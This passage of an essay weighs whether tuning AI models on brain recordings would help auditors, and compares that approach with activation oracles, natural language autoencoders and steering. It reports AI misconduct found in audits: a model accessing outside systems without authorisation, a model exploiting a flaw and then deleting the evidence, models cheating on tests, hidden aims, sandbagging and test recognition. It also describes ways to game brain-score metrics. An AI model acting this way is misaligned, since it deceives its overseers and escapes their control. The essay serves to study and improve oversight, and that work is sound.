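| Train AI in stages that follow evolution | Specification |
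| Infer what the brain's learning optimises | Specification |
| Use neuroscience's methods to interpret AI | Assurance |

"Simulation" means reproducing a human mind, including whatever makes it safe, and this would help with all three kinds of work. Fine-tuning on brain data is the proposal closest to brain alignment, but the table doesn't list it under assurance. The proposal for interpreting AI uses methods from neuroscience, which don't require the AI to resemble a brain. The hope that brain-like models will be easier to audit therefore goes further than the roadmap's own classification.

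The argument for training on brain data is that ordinary training usually rewards a model's answers but not how it reached them. A model that takes a shortcut to the right answer scores as well as one that worked it out, and the difference appears only on new problems. Brain recordings contain traces of how a person reached an answer, so training on them might teach a model to work in a similar way. For example, a reasoning model could use predictions of a person's brain activity as a kind of scratch pad when writing its answer. A Go program could focus its search on the moves that a player's brain activity suggests the player is considering.

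Brain data would be most valuable where people can't explain what they do or might not be honest about it. The roadmap's examples include moral judgment, intent, malice and sycophancy, which are close to what an auditor wants to know about a model. But Mineault and colleagues had not yet seen a clear demonstration of brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety. The most encouraging results they cite come from three families of speech models. Training these models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories made them better at tasks that depend on meaning and less reliant on low-level features of the sound. These results show that brain data can make a model more capable, but they don't show that it makes the model easier to inspect.

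Brain alignment might also help auditors translate between a model's concepts and ours. To check whether a medical model is protecting patients, an auditor has to find what in the model represents "the patient is recovering". Alignment researchers call this problem ontology identification, and it should be easier if the model divides up the world as people do. But the model might instead represent "the chart says the patient is recovering". The two concepts agree whenever the chart is right, so comparing the model with brain data on ordinary cases could give both nearly the same score. They differ when somebody falsifies a chart, which is when the auditor most needs to know which one the model uses.

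Human brains are also not a standard of good conduct, and a model that faithfully copied human deception would deceive people. The roadmap acknowledges that people fight wars and have systematic biases, and it recommends copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate.

### How much brain data would it take?

Brain recordings are noisy, so relating them to a model takes many hours of data from each person. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* recommends at least tens of hours per person and ideally hundreds. The Courtois NeuroMod project recorded people's brain activity while they watched six seasons of *Friends*, or roughly 50 hours. The paper also collects estimates of how much information each kind of data yields, to compare brain recordings with cheaper sources.

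| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 39 |
| Electrodes, decoding attempted speech | 13.33 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 6.95 |
| EEG, spelling | 1.31 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding intended movements | 0.087 |

At 6.95 bits per second, 100 hours of fMRI would yield 2.5 million bits. A person talking at an ordinary pace conveys that much in about 18 hours, or roughly 160,000 words. The Pythia models described earlier, which are small by current standards, each learned from more than a million times as much text. The comparison is rough, because the rates come from different tasks and depend on how good the decoders were. Still, brain recordings could supply only a tiny fraction of a large model's training data.

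A small dataset can change a large model. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter language model new behaviours using as few as 6,000 conversations per behaviour, only half of which demonstrated it. But a conversation shows a model exactly what to do, whereas a brain scan is a noisy measurement of many processes at once. An oversight strategy would also have to make thousands of features easier to read, including many that no story or film used during scanning had activated.

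According to the roadmap, brain recordings would be worth collecting if they gave more information per dollar than behaviour does, or information that behaviour can't give at all. fMRI is unlikely to give more per dollar, because it needs dedicated rooms, technicians and coolant for the magnets. The roadmap considers implanted electrodes, electrode grids on the brain's surface and functional ultrasound better candidates for large-scale collection. The first two require surgery, which limits who can take part. Ultrasound currently yields very little information, but it records from only a tiny volume of brain, which better devices could greatly enlarge.

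That leaves information people can't or won't put into words. The roadmap suggests recording people while they play games that involve cooperation and guessing what others think, including poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. Players bluff in both, so these recordings would be closer to what an auditor needs than recordings of people watching a sitcom. Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to fine-tune a model on recordings from games.

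### Who would pay for it?

The developer would bear most of the burden, including any loss of performance, while auditors, users and the public would get most of the benefit. In the experiments described earlier, a small vision transformer made about 6 per cent more mistakes after tuning on brain recordings, and DINOv2 made about 44 per cent more after tuning on people's similarity judgments. A company whose competitors skip the tuning would be tempted to skip it too, or to tune a copy for the auditors and sell the untuned original.

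Tuning doesn't always reduce performance, as the speech models show. If it made models more capable, developers would have their own reasons to do it, but it might not fit the roadmap's preference for methods that improve safety without drastically increasing capability.

A regulator could spread the cost by requiring every developer to reach a minimum brain score, but developers would then have a reason to raise the score as cheaply as possible.

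### When the score becomes a target

The easiest way to raise neural predictivity might leave a model's original features unchanged. Suppose a developer adds units to one layer that copy the activations of a public model with a high brain score, and the next layer ignores them. The model's answers stay the same, and so do the features an auditor has to read. But neural predictivity goes up, because the regression that predicts brain activity from that layer can use the copied units.

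The same trick works on RSA if the added units are active enough. Suppose that in the original units, the squared distance is 16 between a dog and a wolf, and 4 between a dog and a teapot. The copied units reverse this order, as the brain does, with squared distances of 1 and 9. Doubling the copied units' activity multiplies these by four, to 4 and 36. Squared distances add up across units, so the layer's totals are 20 for the wolf and 40 for the teapot, which matches the brain's order.

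Something similar could happen without any intention to cheat. Training changes a model in whatever way lowers its loss, and a loss that rewards predicting brain activity doesn't require the rest of the model to use the features behind those predictions.

Auditors could make this harder by trying to predict the model's units from the recordings, because most of the original units would be as unpredictable as before. Testing on unpublished recordings wouldn't be enough, since the copied units would predict those too. Auditors could also switch off the units that match the brain best, which should damage the model's performance if it uses them. But these checks take up time that brain alignment was supposed to save.

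### Which tools find hidden aims?

Much auditing consists of reading records of what a model has done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts led to three of the cases. It missed some transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic later found the fourth case among those. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found no other cases as serious.

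A search like this can find what a model did but may not reveal its aim. Researchers compare methods for finding aims by planting one in a model and checking whether an auditor discovers it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in their models and found that the best tool depended on the behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The table shows how often the auditing agent identified this behaviour in 16 attempts.

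| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Many varied openings for the model's replies | 15 |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 15 |

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model tuned to answer questions about the model's internal activity. In this case, SAE features for AI governance and criticism of governments led the agent to ask about AI policy. Auditors hope readable features will help in this way, but the two tools that used only the model's outputs worked better.

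Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Tools for inspecting the model's internals didn't help the agent find this. The agent succeeded by making the model write the user's side of a conversation, which produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this method, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

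Even a relevant, readable feature didn't always lead the agent to the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. SAEs revealed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

Results also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For these, tools that analyse a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Aims that develop on their own may be harder to find, because deliberately training an aim into a model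 changes only a small and fairly readable part of it.

In an exercise cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams of human auditors also discovered a hidden objective planted in a model. In another exercise, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose, so auditors need tools that examine a model's internals.

One such tool compares a model with an earlier version of itself. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They subtracted the original model's activity from the tuned model's and gave the difference to an oracle. An auditing agent then used the oracle's answers to form a hypothesis. The oracle had not been trained on such differences.

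### Turning activity into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a model's activity without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy turns a representation h into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct h from the text alone. Training reduces the error of the reconstruction ĥ, so the text has to carry information about the original activity. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers validate released NLAs by the share of variation they recover:

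1 − Σ|h − ĥ|² / Σ|h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average representation. If the total variation is 100 and the reconstructions miss 30 of it, the score is 0.7.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the text is true. If "the user is a doctor" helps the second copy reconstruct the activity, training rewards that description whether or not the model represents the user as a doctor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly encourage faithful descriptions, so they checked their main findings with other methods.

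Anthropic already uses NLAs in audits. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two more examples. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found signs that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

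Features for graders and concealed evidence are much more specific than those that brain recordings have so far identified in language models. NLAs also don't require the developer to retrain the model or accept lower accuracy.

Their main weakness, which activation oracles share, is that an auditor can't easily tell when they are wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles answered only 17 to 65 per cent of the tested samples correctly, and that current oracles lack the confidence estimate an auditor needs. Simpler tools are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that uses a single linear formula per layer to identify the concepts a model represents there. Their preliminary version discards noisy measurements that had distorted the formula, and is better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

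### How much can current audits rule out?

Developers have often monitored models by reading the reasoning they write before answering, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible and that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

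Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended) that it doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of the actual training, and a direct assessment of the models. It says each of these four grounds makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent they are of each other.

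Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

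Better evidence about hidden aims would therefore be valuable, but a brain score doesn't provide it. To strengthen Anthropic's argument, researchers would have to show that models with hidden aims score lower, or that auditors find hidden aims more often in models that score higher, and nobody appears to have shown either.

### Training for readable features directly

Developers who want a readable image model could train it, without brain recordings, to agree with people about broad categories and to use features that each cover a small area. In the six-model study described earlier, both properties were associated with better human understanding, though the evidence for agreement about broad categories was weak.

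A company that builds a model for chest X-rays could test this by tuning one copy for both properties and leaving another untuned. It could train the same fault into both copies, such as reliance on a hospital's stamp, and measure how often inspectors find it. It should also plant a fault that involves the whole film, such as reliance on a difference in exposure between two machines. If inspectors found the reliance on the stamp more often in the tuned copy but the reliance on exposure less often, the tuning would have made some faults harder to find.

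It is less clear how to do this for language models. The nearest equivalent of a local feature might be one that responds to only a few words, but even models with random connection strengths have many such features.

Better network design may also make models easier to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata revisits the image classifier InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that design changes originally meant to help deep layers learn raised the share of interpretable units to between 99 and 100 per cent, without a larger model or different training data. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of the unit responses examined had one main meaning.

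Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's confusing units, and that a unit's seemingly unrelated responses often grew out of one another. For example, a language-model unit that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If this account is right, ordinary networks are less tangled than the argument for copying the brain's code assumes. But the percentages depend on what counts as one meaning and on how weak a response must be to be ignored. They are also hard to reconcile with the 2023 finding that people found newer image models no easier to understand than InceptionV1. Repeating those human tests on the redesigned network would show whether it is easier to understand.

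### Borrowing neuroscience's methods

Neuroscientists have long experience of studying a system that nobody designed. They compare activity under two conditions, stimulate some cells and silence others. A common version for artificial networks subtracts the average activity in one condition from the average in another:

v = h̄₁ − h̄₂

Researchers then add v to the model's activity, or subtract it, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

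*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Like Anthropic's team, Nanda and colleagues have shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems.

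These interventions can also mislead auditors. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed their models towards honesty, the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. The models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate false leads. Auditors therefore have to check the results in other ways, but these checks don't require brain scans.

### What would earn brain alignment a place?

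For brain alignment to be workable, brain-tuned models would first have to be easier to audit than equally accurate models tuned on shuffled recordings. Researchers could test this with the public models and auditing agent from Sheshadri and colleagues. They could take one model for each of the 14 behaviours, tune one copy on real recordings and another on shuffled ones, and check that both copies still showed the behaviour. Running the agent 16 times on each copy would give 224 attempts per group. If success rates were near 35 per cent and attempts were independent, a difference of about nine percentage points would be statistically significant. Repeated attempts on the same model aren't independent, so the real threshold would be higher.

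The advantage would also have to remain when the agent can use an NLA or an activation oracle. If brain tuning raised the success rate by ten points without these tools but did not raise it with them, a developer would have little reason to pay for scans. The tuned model would also have to perform well enough for the developer to release it, since otherwise the audit would cover a model that nobody uses.

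Brain data are most likely to pass such a test where cheaper data are inadequate. For instance, brain recordings of poker players might help researchers build a better detector of deception. To test this fairly, researchers would train one detector with the recordings and another with only the players' reports of when they bluffed, then try both on models with planted deception.

Few researchers work on this question. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a 2025 review of AI safety research, counts six papers on connections between AI systems and human brains and learning, compared with 11 on monitoring concepts inside models and 15 on altering models' activity. Researchers should run a small, inexpensive trial with public models and existing brain recordings before anyone pays for hundreds of hours of new scans.
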